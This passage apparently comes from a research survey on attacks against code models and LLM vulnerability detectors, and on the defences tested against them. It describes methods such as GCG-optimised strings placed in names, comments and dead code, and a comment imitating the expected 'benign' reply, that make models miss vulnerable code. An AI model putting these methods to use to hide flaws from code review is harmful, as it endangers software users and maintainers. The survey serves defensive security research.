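*LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) tries to stop irrelevant text from affecting a detector by removing it first. One fine-tuned language model writes a query that searches the code property graph for a potentially vulnerable path. A program then extracts that path and the statements that affect it, which shortens the functions in PrimeVul by about 68%. A second fine-tuned model, with 32 billion parameters, classifies the resulting slice as vulnerable or safe.

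They tested four of Risse and Böhme's edits on three datasets. Deleting comments changed nothing, because the slices contain none. Their PrimeVul test set has only 40 vulnerable and 40 safe functions, and the published rates for it correspond to the following counts.

| Edit | Vulnerable functions flagged, of 40 | Safe functions flagged, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Rename parameters | 19 | 0 |
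| Insert dead code | 13 | 0 |
| Move the code into a separate function | 27 | 13 |

Lekssays and colleagues report that edits generally lower precision and raise recall on PrimeVul. In their counts, only moving the code into a separate function had this effect, because it made the detector flag more functions, both vulnerable and safe. Adding dead code lowered recall without affecting precision, and renaming produced a net change of one function. The sample is so small that even the loss of five detections under dead code is weak evidence.

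The same edits had different effects on other datasets, so a detector's response to an edit on one dataset is a poor guide to its response on another. On FormAI, a collection of C programs written by language models, no edit changed F1 by more than two points. On SVEN, a hand-checked set of real security fixes, adding dead code lowered recall from 95.3% to 62.8% but raised accuracy from 60.2% to 62.2%. Accuracy rose because the share of safe functions that the detector wrongly flagged fell from about three quarters to under 40%, which more than offset the loss of a third of its correct detections.

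Lekssays and colleagues edited the slices, not the original functions. An attacker would have to edit the function before the detector extracts slices from it, and the extraction might remove dead code or be misled by it. The experiment therefore tests the second model but not the robustness of the complete system.

### Renaming in code search

Models trained for other tasks also depend on names. Code search engines find code that matches a description in ordinary language. An embedding model turns the description and each stored piece of code into vectors, and the engine ranks the code by how closely its vector matches the description's. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) renamed identifiers to push irrelevant code to the top of the results.

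Suppose a user searches for "sort a list of names", and the attacker wants a function that deletes files to rank highly. Renaming the function's variables to `names` and `sorted_list` brings its vector closer to the query's without changing what it does. The attack uses gradients from CodeT5+, a small open model, to predict which new tokens would raise the similarity most. It also favours tokens close to the words of the query and keeps the naming style of the original code.

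The usual measure of search quality is the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the right code comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth, and the measure averages these scores over all queries. Wang and colleagues first gave each query its own pool of Python code and altered 10% of the irrelevant pieces to match that query. They then used a single pool of 500 pieces for 20 queries and added 20 altered pieces, one aimed at each query.

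| Search model | Separate pools: before | Separate pools: after | Shared pool: before | Shared pool: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 74.1% | 1.8% | 79.0% | 40.8% |
| OASIS | 80.6% | 6.0% | 78.9% | 67.0% |
| Nomic-embed-code | 83.0% | 6.0% | 81.2% | 66.8% |
| Voyage-code-3 | 87.1% | 9.5% | not tested | not tested |

With separate pools, every model lost more than 70 percentage points. The attacker optimised the new names only on CodeT5+, so the other rows measure how well the attack transfers to other models. Greater size did not prevent the loss in Nomic-embed-code, which is about 60 times as large as CodeT5+, or in Voyage-code-3, a commercial model whose weights are not public.

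The shared-pool results are closer to what a real attacker could achieve, because all users of a search engine search the same collection. In the shared pool, the altered code often ranked first, but the right answer usually stayed in the top five. With only five altered pieces of code, each aimed at four queries, the mean reciprocal rank fell by four to six points.

The attack can achieve most of its effect without gradients. On CodeT5+, the complete attack raised the similarity score by 38.9 points on a scale of 100, and a version that chose new names only by their closeness to the query's words raised it by 30.9. On Nomic-embed-code, the simpler version came closer to the complete attack, with a rise of 35.4 points compared with 39.3. Matching words therefore had a strong influence on both models, regardless of what the code did.

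Relying on names is less clearly a mistake in code search than in vulnerability detection. Programmers choose names to describe what code does, and users' queries often contain the same words, whereas renaming a buffer does not make an overflow any less dangerous. But a search model that gives names this much weight can rank a function highly for a task it does not perform, and anyone who can add code to the collection can exploit that.

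## How large language models respond

Names, comments and disabled code are part of a large language model's prompt, so editing them can change its answer even when the program's behaviour stays the same. A large language model might be less sensitive to such edits than a code search model, because it can reason step by step about what a function does, while a code search model only has to match text with code.

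Sun and colleagues tested six language models as vulnerability detectors on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions, 3,000 from PrimeVul and 1,000 each from BigVul and DiverseVul. The models had to reply with a label and the name of a vulnerable variable. The prompt told them not to explain their answer, so the main results don't show how they would respond if they wrote out their reasoning first.

### One string for every function

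The attack has five variants: renaming a variable, adding a comment, defining an unused macro, adding a disabled preprocessor block, and adding a dead branch. Each variant puts an optimised string in the text it adds or changes. The same string has to work on every function, so the attacker searches for it only once.

For a function x and a string s, the search tries to raise the log-odds of the answer "benign":

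J(s; x) = log p(benign | x with s) − log p(vulnerable | x with s)

This number is positive when the model considers "benign" the more likely answer. The search maximises its average over ten vulnerable functions:

J(s) = (1/10) × [J(s; x₁) + J(s; x₂) + … + J(s; x₁₀)]

Suppose that there were only two functions, and that a string changed the model's probabilities as follows.

| Function | p(vulnerable) without the string | J without it | p(vulnerable) with the string | J with it |
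|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −1.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.95 | −2.94 | 0.70 | −0.85 |
| Average | | −2.17 | | −0.22 |

The string hides A but not B. The search algorithm would still rank it above no string, because the average is higher, and would keep searching for a string that also hides B.

To find the string, Sun and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers had used to make chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse. For each position in the string, the gradient indicates which replacement tokens should raise the average. The method builds many candidate strings from these tokens, runs the model on them, keeps the best and repeats. DAMP uses gradients in a similar way but looks for one new name for one program. Sun and colleagues also restricted the characters allowed in each carrier, since a variable name can't contain a space and a string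 in a comment must not end the comment early.

### Reusing the strings on other models

Sun and colleagues optimised the strings on a surrogate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and then used them unchanged on the six target models. The table gives the conditional attack success rate for each variant. The last column gives the share of detected functions that at least one variant hid.

| Target model | New name | Comment | Disabled block | Unused macro | Dead branch | At least one |
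|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 64.5% | 99.0% | 96.3% | 59.8% | 99.68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26.9% | 91.5% | 98.8% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 99.38% |
| CodeAstra | 4.7% | 78.6% | 42.6% | 75.5% | 72.1% | 95.00% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 86.8% | 1.6% | 87.72% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 65.5% | 71.6% | 42.4% | 19.1% | 87.00% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10.6% | 18.3% | 28.1% | 21.6% | 17.6% | 44.04% |

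The attack worked on GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini even though their weights are hidden. An attacker who reuses a string needs only one query per edited function, while a search such as STRIKE sends hundreds.

Success rates depend heavily on the variant. The four variants other than the unused macro together hid at most 7.1% of the functions StarCoder2-15B had detected, so the model would have looked almost immune if Sun and colleagues had left the macro out. Placement also mattered. In a test with strings optimised directly on Llama 3.1, a comment in the middle of the function succeeded 22.9% of the time, compared with 74.9% for one after it. The main results use only one placement per variant, so an attacker who tried several could do better.

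The largest of three surrogates produced the most effective names for attacking Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Names optimised on the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 26.9% of the time, compared with 6.9% and 6.4% for those from the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. All three surrogates belong to the same family as the target, so the experiment doesn't show whether size matters as much when the families differ.

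GPT-5-mini's lower figures could mean that the model is more robust or that the surrogate was a poor match for it. To find out, Sun and colleagues gave it names optimised on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and success rose only from 10.6% to 13.4%. They conclude that a weak surrogate doesn't explain the result. This conclusion is tentative because the test covered only names, the least effective variant, and the new surrogate came from the same family as the old one.

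### Optimising on the target itself

Sun and colleagues also optimised strings directly on the three targets in the next table. Each cell gives two success rates, first with the surrogate's string and then with the string optimised on the target.

| Target model | New name | Comment | Disabled block | Unused macro | Dead branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% → 43.5% | 64.5% → 42.0% | 99.0% → 99.0% | 96.3% → 65.5% | 59.8% → 86.7% |
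| CodeAstra | 4.7% → 85.4% | 78.6% → 63.1% | 42.6% → 16.6% | 75.5% → 98.9% | 72.1% → 97.5% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 1.3% → 16.3% | 4.0% → 69.6% | 0.2% → 5.5% | 86.8% → 85.3% | 1.6% → 32.9% |

CodeAstra flagged 3,454 vulnerable functions on clean input, but it missed 3,450 of them (99.88%) under at least one of the five strings optimised on it.

Access to the weights raised the success rate in nine of the fifteen cases, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one. An attacker who has the weights can also use the surrogate's strings, so a lower figure means that the search on the target got stuck, not that the target is safer. Sun and colleagues saw a similar difficulty when they recorded the search on the surrogate. The loss fell steadily for names, but for comments it soon began to oscillate without improving. They suggest that gradients from different functions keep pointing in similar directions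 for names because names can contain only a small set of characters.

These figures are therefore not a worst case, although Sun and colleagues describe direct optimisation as an upper bound.

### Optimised strings and ordinary text

A high success rate doesn't show that the optimisation was necessary. Sun and colleagues tried random variable names as a baseline, and these hid 7% to 30% of the detected functions, depending on the model. Names optimised directly on the target model did much better, with success rates of 85.4% against CodeAstra and 92.6% against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

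Names taken from the surrogate had success rates of 1.3% to 34.7% across the six models, which was not clearly better than random names. If the range for random names covers the same models, the surrogate's names did worse than random ones against CodeAstra and StarCoder2-15B. This may be partly because an attack counts as failed if the new name stops the code from compiling. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that an attacker with access to a model's weights can find unusually misleading names, but little evidence that these names keep their advantage on another model.

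Optimisation mattered for comments, because random text of the same length succeeded far less often. The macro, the disabled block and the dead branch had no such control. These variants place the optimised string inside fixed text that also contains reassuring words, and this fixed text may explain part of their success. Llama 3.1's results are consistent with this explanation, since the disabled block hid 99.03% of the functions the model had detected, whether the string was optimised on the surrogate or on Llama 3.1 itself. Testing the block with a random string, or with none, would separate the effect of the optimised string from that of the fixed text.

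A readable comment can also get code past a model, and it takes no computation to produce. When Sun and colleagues added a comment containing the answer "benign" in the format that the prompt asked for, between 55% and 99% of the functions that the model had previously flagged passed, depending on the model. They treat this as a separate weakness because the comment imitates the expected reply and doesn't test how well the model understands the code, but both weaknesses matter to anyone who relies on such a scanner.

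The optimised strings did not depend on the exact wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked only whether the code was vulnerable, the disabled block succeeded 99.7% of the time and the comment 97.2%. Random variation in the answers also made little difference. GPT-4o missed 85.2% of the functions under at least one variant at a more random setting, and 87.0% at its least random setting.

### How much the detectors had to lose

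An attack on a detector matters most if the detector was useful beforehand, so the next table compares how often five of the models flagged vulnerable and safe functions before any edit. StarCoder2-15B is missing because Sun and colleagues give no false-positive rate for it. The last column shows the recall that remained against an attacker who could try all five of the surrogate's strings.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Difference, in points | Vulnerable functions flagged under every variant |
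|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 19.2 | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 14.2 | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | 11.4 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 9.8 | 6.0% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | −0.9 | 3.5% |

CodeAstra could barely tell safe functions from vulnerable ones before the attack, so the 99.88% result shows that an attacker can control its answer, but not that the attack disabled a working detector. Projects could hardly use CodeAstra to block code, because it would reject most safe contributions.

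GPT-5-mini was the best at distinguishing vulnerable functions from safe ones, but it still did so poorly. After the attacks, it flagged 41.2% of the vulnerable functions, a smaller share than it flagged of unedited safe functions.

Sun and colleagues argue that the attacks hide real flaws, citing as evidence that safe functions kept their "benign" label after the edits. But the search had optimised the strings to produce that label, so they were unlikely to remove it. The claim could have been tested on the safe functions in the same sample that the models had wrongly flagged. CodeAstra had flagged 350 of the 500, GPT-5-mini 272 and GPT-4o 181. If the strings changed these labels to "benign" as often as they hid flaws, they would be changing the answer regardless of the code.

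Label errors add some uncertainty. If the sampled functions are as reliable as their source datasets were in Zhang and Chen's checks, about 75% of the 5,000 have confirmed flaws, about 12% have wrong labels, and the rest are undecided. The wrong labels are too few to explain success rates near 100%, but they mean some apparent evasions were correct answers.

### Obfuscation can hide or expose a flaw

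Edits that nobody has optimised against a model can still change its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In a December 2025 study, Li and colleagues classified 19 obfuscation techniques and applied them to 565 vulnerable files in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. They tested 15 language models from the DeepSeek, OpenAI, Qwen and Llama families. They counted a detection only if the model named the right type of vulnerability, but it could name other types too.

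Li and colleagues describe lost detections as the dominant effect on most of the datasets, but they also found many flaws that a model reported only after obfuscation. The numbers of successful and failed detections changed little overall. The table gives the detection rates of four models on the 143 C files from PrimeVul.

| Model | Original code | Meaningless names | Comments deleted | Flattened control flow | Virtualised code |
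|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 24% | 35% | 30% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 15% | 22% | 22% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 7% | 11% | 15% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 4% |

Virtualisation, which relies on a custom interpreter, impaired the models most. On C and C++ files, it hid up to about 80% of the flaws the models had found in the original code. Moving part of a program into another language, such as assembly, hid about 75%. Deleting comments helped both DeepSeek models but not GPT-4o, and meaningless names helped only Qwen2.5-32B.

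Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation sometimes helps by removing misleading surface cues, so the model attends more to patterns related to the vulnerability. A reassuring comment could be such a cue. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, stripping comments and preprocessor directives from unedited code also made Llama 3.1 detect 8.6% more vulnerable functions. This result fits the explanation for comments, but it doesn't explain why flattening control flow would help.

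Low detection rates could explain some of the gains more simply. Qwen2.5-32B found about 11 of the 143 flaws in the original C files and missed about 132. If an edit only changed its answers at random, new detections among a small share of the 132 could outnumber the losses among the 11. GPT-4o also wrote all the obfuscated versions, and a language model that rewrites a whole file can accidentally repair a flaw or make it more obvious. Because all the files were vulnerable, a higher detection rate could mean either that a model understood the code better or that it began to report more types of vulnerability.

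Models with fewer than eight billion parameters were noticeably less stable than larger ones, but above that size, adding parameters helped less and less. Models trained to reason before answering found more flaws in the original code but were also more sensitive to obfuscation.

### Whether a correct explanation survives

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. In an example from *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled a function vulnerable but attributed the vulnerability to a call to `sprintf`. The flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, which the model had described as good practice. A developer who followed this explanation would have left the flaw in place.

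Lu and colleagues asked ten language models to judge whether code was vulnerable and to name the root cause, the specific mistake that makes it vulnerable. GPT-5 then compared each stated cause with a reference explanation. It agreed with the researchers on about 95% of a sample they had judged by hand. The ten models first examined 114 real vulnerabilities and their repaired versions, and 30.3% of their correct verdicts came with a wrong root cause.

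Lu and colleagues tested whether correct explanations depend on how the code is written, using 100 small programs from the public Juliet collection. They removed comments and names that revealed the answer, then rewrote the programs with 26 kinds of edit, such as renaming variables and adding dead code. They left the lines that caused each flaw unchanged. Every edited program had to compile, and two researchers checked that it still behaved as before.

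The F1 scores in the table count a flaw as found only if the model also identified the right cause. The basic prompt contained no hint, while the guided prompt specified a type of vulnerability to check for.

| Model | Basic prompt, before edits | Basic prompt, after edits | Guided prompt, before edits | Guided prompt, after edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1% | 72.1% | 88.7% | 65.2% |
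| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4 | 69.2% | 23.6% | 92.8% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 22.9% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.8% | 12.0% | 68.9% | 44.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5% | 11.9% | 67.3% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 24.1% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| Average of all ten models | 53.5% | 26.8% | 62.0% | 47.5% |

Lu and colleagues report average drops of 26.7 and 14.5 percentage points, which they write as percentages. With the basic prompt, the average score fell by half.

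With the basic prompt, the published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right cause for 38 of 50 vulnerable programs before the edits and for 12 of 52 after them. Its false alarms rose from 22 to 41, and Grok 4's rose from 20 to 45. A vulnerable program also counts as missed if the model flags it for the wrong reason, so the drop does not mean that the edits made the programs look safe. The edits made the explanations much less reliable, but the scores don't show how many flaws would have got past a scanner that uses only the verdict.

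Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to improve with the guided prompt. Lu and colleagues noticed that its answers mentioned the inserted edits, and suggest that its developer may have trained it to resist them. Its precision and recall support another explanation, that the unusual code may simply have made it more likely to answer "vulnerable". It named the right cause for 41 of 52 vulnerable programs, up from 26 of 50, but its false alarms rose from 25 to 49.

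Some features of the test may exaggerate the effect. The number of vulnerable programs seems to have changed from 50 to 52, so the two sets may not match exactly. Lu and colleagues also don't make clear whether the scores before the edits come from programs that still contained the giveaway comments and names. Juliet is public, so some models may have seen its programs in training. If so, the edits would also remove an advantage unrelated to reasoning.

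### Predicting what a program returns

Researchers have also tested whether models can follow a program's execution after an edit. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska gave nine models a Python program and an input and asked for the output. The programs came from two public benchmarks: 479 solutions to programming contests from LiveCodeBench and 800 short functions from CRUXEval. The researchers can easily check each answer by running the program. Predicting the output for one input is also easier than detecting a vulnerability, which requires working out whether any input could cause harm.

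On LiveCodeBench, partly unrolling a loop lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3's from 100% to 29.6%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the strongest models are highly sensitive to structural rewrites.

However, all nine models, strong or weak, kept a suspiciously similar share of their original score after unrolling, between 24% and 33%. This would happen if the edit could be applied to only about 30% of the programs and the rest were counted as failures. A model that answered every question correctly before and after the edit would then fall from 100% to 30%. The same problem could affect loop conversions and swapped branches, since many programs have no suitable loop or condition. This explanation is an inference from the scores, but until the researchers publish results for the edited programs alone, the largest drops are weak evidence of fragility.

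Renaming applies to nearly every program, so its results are easier to interpret. It raised the accuracy of eight of the nine models on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because each program could have two renamed versions, which gave a model a second chance to answer correctly. The exception was Gemini 3, whose accuracy fell to 68.1%. A lack of suitable programs can't explain this drop, because GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% on the renamed programs.

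*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reports the opposite pattern on CRUXEval. The table compares the two studies' results for renaming on this benchmark.

| Study | GPT-5.2, original names | GPT-5.2, new names | Gemini 3, original names | Gemini 3, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orvalho and Kwiatkowska | 86.0% | 87.0% | 76.8% | 66.2% |
| Spiess and colleagues | 99.2% | 75.8% | 99.2% | 98.4% |

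The studies used different prompts and names. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used random letters, while Spiess and colleagues used common names from large Python projects out of context. In the second study, structural rewrites and dead code also affected GPT-5.2 more than Gemini 3 Pro, which still scored 95.8% when GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 76.4%.

Two further experiments by Spiess and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2's drop has little to do with the edits. When they changed only the programs' inputs, its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 79.6%. When they changed neither programs nor inputs but added instructions about data types and errors to the prompt, it fell to 76.2%. Both departures from the published benchmark had about the same effect as renaming. One likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 had seen the benchmark in training and that its usual accuracy on such programs is closer to 76%. Spiess and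 colleagues interpret the drop as brittleness and don't test this alternative.

A model can look fragile on a public benchmark if the edits only make the test unfamiliar to it. This can also happen with vulnerability detectors tested on Juliet or on old public code.

### An agent that traces attacks through a repository

The tests so far gave a model one program or file and asked for an answer. An agent can instead search a whole project, follow a value from file to file and keep notes. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for vulnerabilities in software for AI agents. Its analysis stage searches the source code for a path from data that an attacker controls to a sensitive operation, such as running a command. A separate stage then tries the attack on a running copy of the software. Both stages used GPT-5.1-Codex in the main experiments.

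To test how much the analysis depends on surface features, Liang and colleagues chose 20 known vulnerabilities and edited the projects that contained them. They renamed functions, classes and local variables, removed comments and moved the vulnerable file. Each edited project had to start and pass a basic test, and the known exploit still had to work on it. These checks give unusually strong evidence that the flaws survived, because they go beyond compiling the code or checking its ordinary output.

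Liang and colleagues ran the analysis three times on each original and each edited project, which gave 60 pairs of runs.

| Outcome | Pairs of runs |
|---|---|
| Found the vulnerability before and after the edits | 39 |
| Found it only before | 4 |
| Found it only after | 2 |
| Missed it both times | 15 |

The share of runs that found the vulnerability fell from 71.7% (43 of 60) on the original projects to 68.3% (41 of 60) on the edited ones. Four of the 43 original successes (9.3%) became failures. The edits may not have caused even those four failures, because the success rate on the original projects also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

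This effect is much smaller than those on single functions. The system's ability to run code doesn't explain the difference, because the mutation test scored only the analysis stage, which reads the project without running it. The system's step-by-step data tracing and the extra context in a whole project may each have helped, but the test can't separate these possibilities because it didn't include a simpler system that used the same model on the same edited projects.

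The edits were also mild compared with those of Sun and colleagues. Nobody had optimised them against the model, and they left loops, conditions and data flow unchanged. They removed helpful names and comments but added no false ones. In *RUSTMIZAN*, false names and comments did much more damage than neutral edits. AgentXploit's result therefore shows that its analysis depends little on names, comments and file locations, but not that it would withstand an attacker who uses them to mislead it.

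Other agents have had more trouble with structural changes. Li and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and Codex with GPT-5-Codex on their obfuscated files. Both agents detected more flaws than the models did on their own, but obfuscation still hid some flaws and exposed others. Assembly code and virtualisation caused the most trouble.

### Which models the results cover

The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and most of them did not look for vulnerabilities in single C functions.

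| Study | Task | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | detecting vulnerable C and C++ functions | GPT-5-mini |
| Li and colleagues | naming the vulnerability in a file | GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex, as agents |
| Lu and colleagues | explaining the flaw in small test programs | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 |
| Orvalho and Kwiatkowska | predicting the output of Python programs | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 |
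| Spiess and colleagues | predicting the output of Python functions | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Liang and colleagues | finding attack paths in whole projects | GPT-5.1-Codex, as an agent |

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, which responded in opposite ways to the same rewrite.

Later models are also not necessarily more stable. Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5 Nano, a small model from August 2025, lost 3.3 points after renaming, while GPT-5.2, a flagship model from that December, lost 23.5. The 87.00% for GPT-4o and the 44.04% for GPT-5-mini therefore apply only to the versions that Sun and colleagues tested, from August 2024 and August 2025 respectively.

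## Defences and what they cost

### Rewriting code into a standard form

Canonicalisation rewrites code into a standard form before the model reads it. If a rewriting step A turns a program P and its edited version T(P) into the same text, then M(A(T(P))) = M(A(P)) for every model M, so the edit can't change the answer. For example, a tool could delete unreachable branches from `greet` and then number its local names in order of appearance. The original and the version with the new buffer name and the false branch would both become:

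```c
void greet(const char *v1) {
    char v2[16];
    strcpy(v2, v1);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", v2);
}
```

The table compares four such steps. Each one also removes something from ordinary code that could help a detector.

| Step | Edits it cancels | What ordinary code loses | Edits it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip comments and preprocessor directives | comments, unused macros, disabled blocks | explanations, sizes defined as macros, code for other builds | renaming, dead branches, structural rewrites |
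| Number the local names | new names for variables and parameters | hints such as `len` or `user_input` | new names for outside functions, all structural rewrites |
| Delete dead code | unused variables, branches behind `if (0)` | traces of forgotten checks | branches that the tool can't recognise as dead |
| Read compiler output | comments, spacing, local names, many small rewrites | names, macros, whatever the optimiser removes | control-flow flattening, virtualisation |

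Stripping preprocessor directives can remove information needed to identify a flaw. If the source contains `#define LEN 16` and declares `char buf[LEN]`, deleting the `#define` leaves a buffer of unknown size. Running the preprocessor would put the 16 into the declaration, but that requires the project's headers and build settings. It would also remove any block excluded from that build, even though the block may run in another build and contain the flaw.

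Replacing names with numbered placeholders works best after dead-code removal. Otherwise, an attacker can declare an unused variable at the top of `greet`, which becomes `v2` and shifts the buffer to `v3`. The tool must also keep names such as `strcpy`, because that function's code isn't in the model's input. Placeholders lowered the balanced accuracy of the pre-trained detectors that Li and colleagues tested by only about one point, so this step may sacrifice little accuracy.

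Yefet and colleagues note that detecting unreachable code is undecidable in general, so no tool can find all dead code. An attacker can exploit this by hiding code behind a condition that is always false but hard to recognise as false, as Pierazzi and colleagues did. Deleting dead code can also remove evidence of a bug. If a function computes the length of `name` but never uses it, the programmer may have forgotten a length check.

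Compiling the code before giving it to the model undoes many edits. Compilers drop comments, turn `8 + 8` into 16 and often produce the same instructions for a `for` loop and a `while` loop. They may also copy the helper `copy_name` back into `greet`, which puts a flaw that the attacker had split between two functions back in one place. However, the code has to compile, and the model has to be trained on compiler output. Optimisation can also remove the flaw. If `greet` never printed the buffer, a compiler could delete the buffer and the copy because nothing uses the result, and the overflow would be missing from the model's input.

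Sun and colleagues tested a sanitiser that strips comments and preprocessor directives. It reduced the success of the comment, macro and disabled-block attacks to zero but had no effect on attacks that used renaming or dead branches. It also changed the models' answers on unedited code, since 57.0% of the functions contained comments and 12.8% contained preprocessor directives.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged, original → stripped | Safe functions flagged, original → stripped |
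|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% → 23.6% | 11.0% → 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% → 33.7% | 16.8% → 18.0% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% → 69.1% | 70.0% → 63.4% |

Sun and colleagues treat these shifts as a drawback because they show that the models' decisions are unstable. But the gap between the two rates widened for all three models, so stripping seems to have made them slightly better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. The changes are small, and the second column is based on only 500 functions. Project-wide stripping would also give the detector consistent input, which matters more than whether its answers match those on the original text.

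Two simple steps could cancel all five of these attacks. Numbering identifiers would remove the optimised name, and deleting branches behind `if (0)` would remove the dead branch. Sun and colleagues did not test this combination. Attackers could still use loop conversions, helper functions and less obvious dead branches.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training tries to make the model itself resistant. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss on the training programs. Adversarial training lowers the average of each program's worst loss:

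minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ(x) of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a program, y is its correct label, Δ(x) is the set of allowed edits and x + δ is the edited program. The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is the usual training. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability, the earlier scores for `greet` give these losses:

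| Version of `greet` | Probability of "vulnerable" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| `buf` becomes `queue` | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| `buf` becomes `queue`, `name` becomes `user` | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| `buf` becomes `text`, `name` becomes `user` | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Ordinary training would reduce the loss of 0.09, and ideal adversarial training would reduce the loss of 0.80. But the greedy search described earlier never tries `text` together with `user`, so training with it would reduce the loss of 0.51 and might leave the most harmful version uncorrected. Adversarial training is only as thorough as its search, which it has to repeat as the weights change.

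Yefet and colleagues compared several defences for code2vec, a model that predicts the names of Java methods. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct predictions that stayed correct under an untargeted DAMP attack.

| Defence | F1 without an attack | Survived renaming | Survived an added unused variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% | 22.8% |
| Mask all variable names, without retraining | 80.0 | 100% | 100% |
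| Mask all variable names and retrain | 90.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Mask only a name that doesn't fit | 97.9 | 74.4% | 96.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 13.6% | 31.1% |

The undefended model has a perfect F1 score because the test includes only methods that it had named correctly. The test leaves out any methods that only a defended model names correctly, so the table may overstate how much each defence reduces performance.

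Masking all names gives complete protection against renaming because it removes the attacker's chosen names from the model's input. Masking lowers F1, but retraining without names recovers about half of the drop. Adversarial training keeps the names and combines the losses on each original method and a renamed version, which made training about three times slower. Adversarial fine-tuning trains a finished model for one pass on renamed versions only. It reduced accuracy more than adversarial training did and gave much less protection. Limiting the model to common names did not help against untargeted renaming. With a vocabulary of 100,000 names, only 2.6% of predictions survived.

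The defence looks for a name that doesn't fit by comparing each variable's vector with the average vector of the other names and constants in the method. It masks the most distant variable if the distance exceeds 2.7, a threshold that Yefet and colleagues chose using separate data. Its effect depended on which wrong answer the attacker wanted. When the target was "mergeFrom", the model withstood almost 100% of attacks, up from 10.4% without the defence, but for "load" the share rose only from 55.7% to 60.3%.

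These results assume that the attacker can see the model but not the filter in front of it. An attacker who knew about the filter could restrict the search to names close enough to the average to pass it. Adversarial training doesn't depend on hiding the defence, because the attacker sees the retrained model's weights.

### Abstaining and pruning the input

*Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) found that adversarial training alone helped only a little. The models it tested predict the types of expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript, such as whether a variable holds a number or a string. The allowed edits include renaming, adding dead code, and changes that preserve the expression's type, such as replacing 2 with 7.

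Five ordinary models were right on 83% to 89% of the unedited test cases. Only 45% to 52% of the cases withstood every edit the attack tried. Adversarial training raised this share by between 0.2 and 7 percentage points, depending on the model. Bielik and Vechev attribute the small gains to the models' use of the entire program for every prediction, which lets any edit affect any answer.

Their method therefore limits what the model reads. Consider a call to `parseInt`, a JavaScript function that turns text into a number. Its result is a number regardless of the surrounding code, so most of the program is irrelevant to the prediction. The method finds the relevant parts in several steps:

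1. It represents the program as a graph and uses gradients to measure how much each node affects the prediction.
2. It looks for the smallest set of edges that still connects the relevant nodes to the place where the model makes its prediction.
3. It removes the other edges, trains the model adversarially on the smaller graph and repeats the process while the graph keeps shrinking.

The decision to keep an edge depends only on the edge's type and the types of the two nodes it connects. If it depended on the whole program, an attacker could change the pruning by editing code elsewhere.

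The model can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Bielik and Vechev train several models in turn, each on the cases where the earlier ones abstained. Later models can use the types that earlier ones predicted. A final model that had to answer every case reached 87.7% accuracy, and 67.0% of the cases withstood every edit. With the same type of graph network, 52.1% of cases withstood every edit after ordinary training and 57.9% after adversarial training alone.

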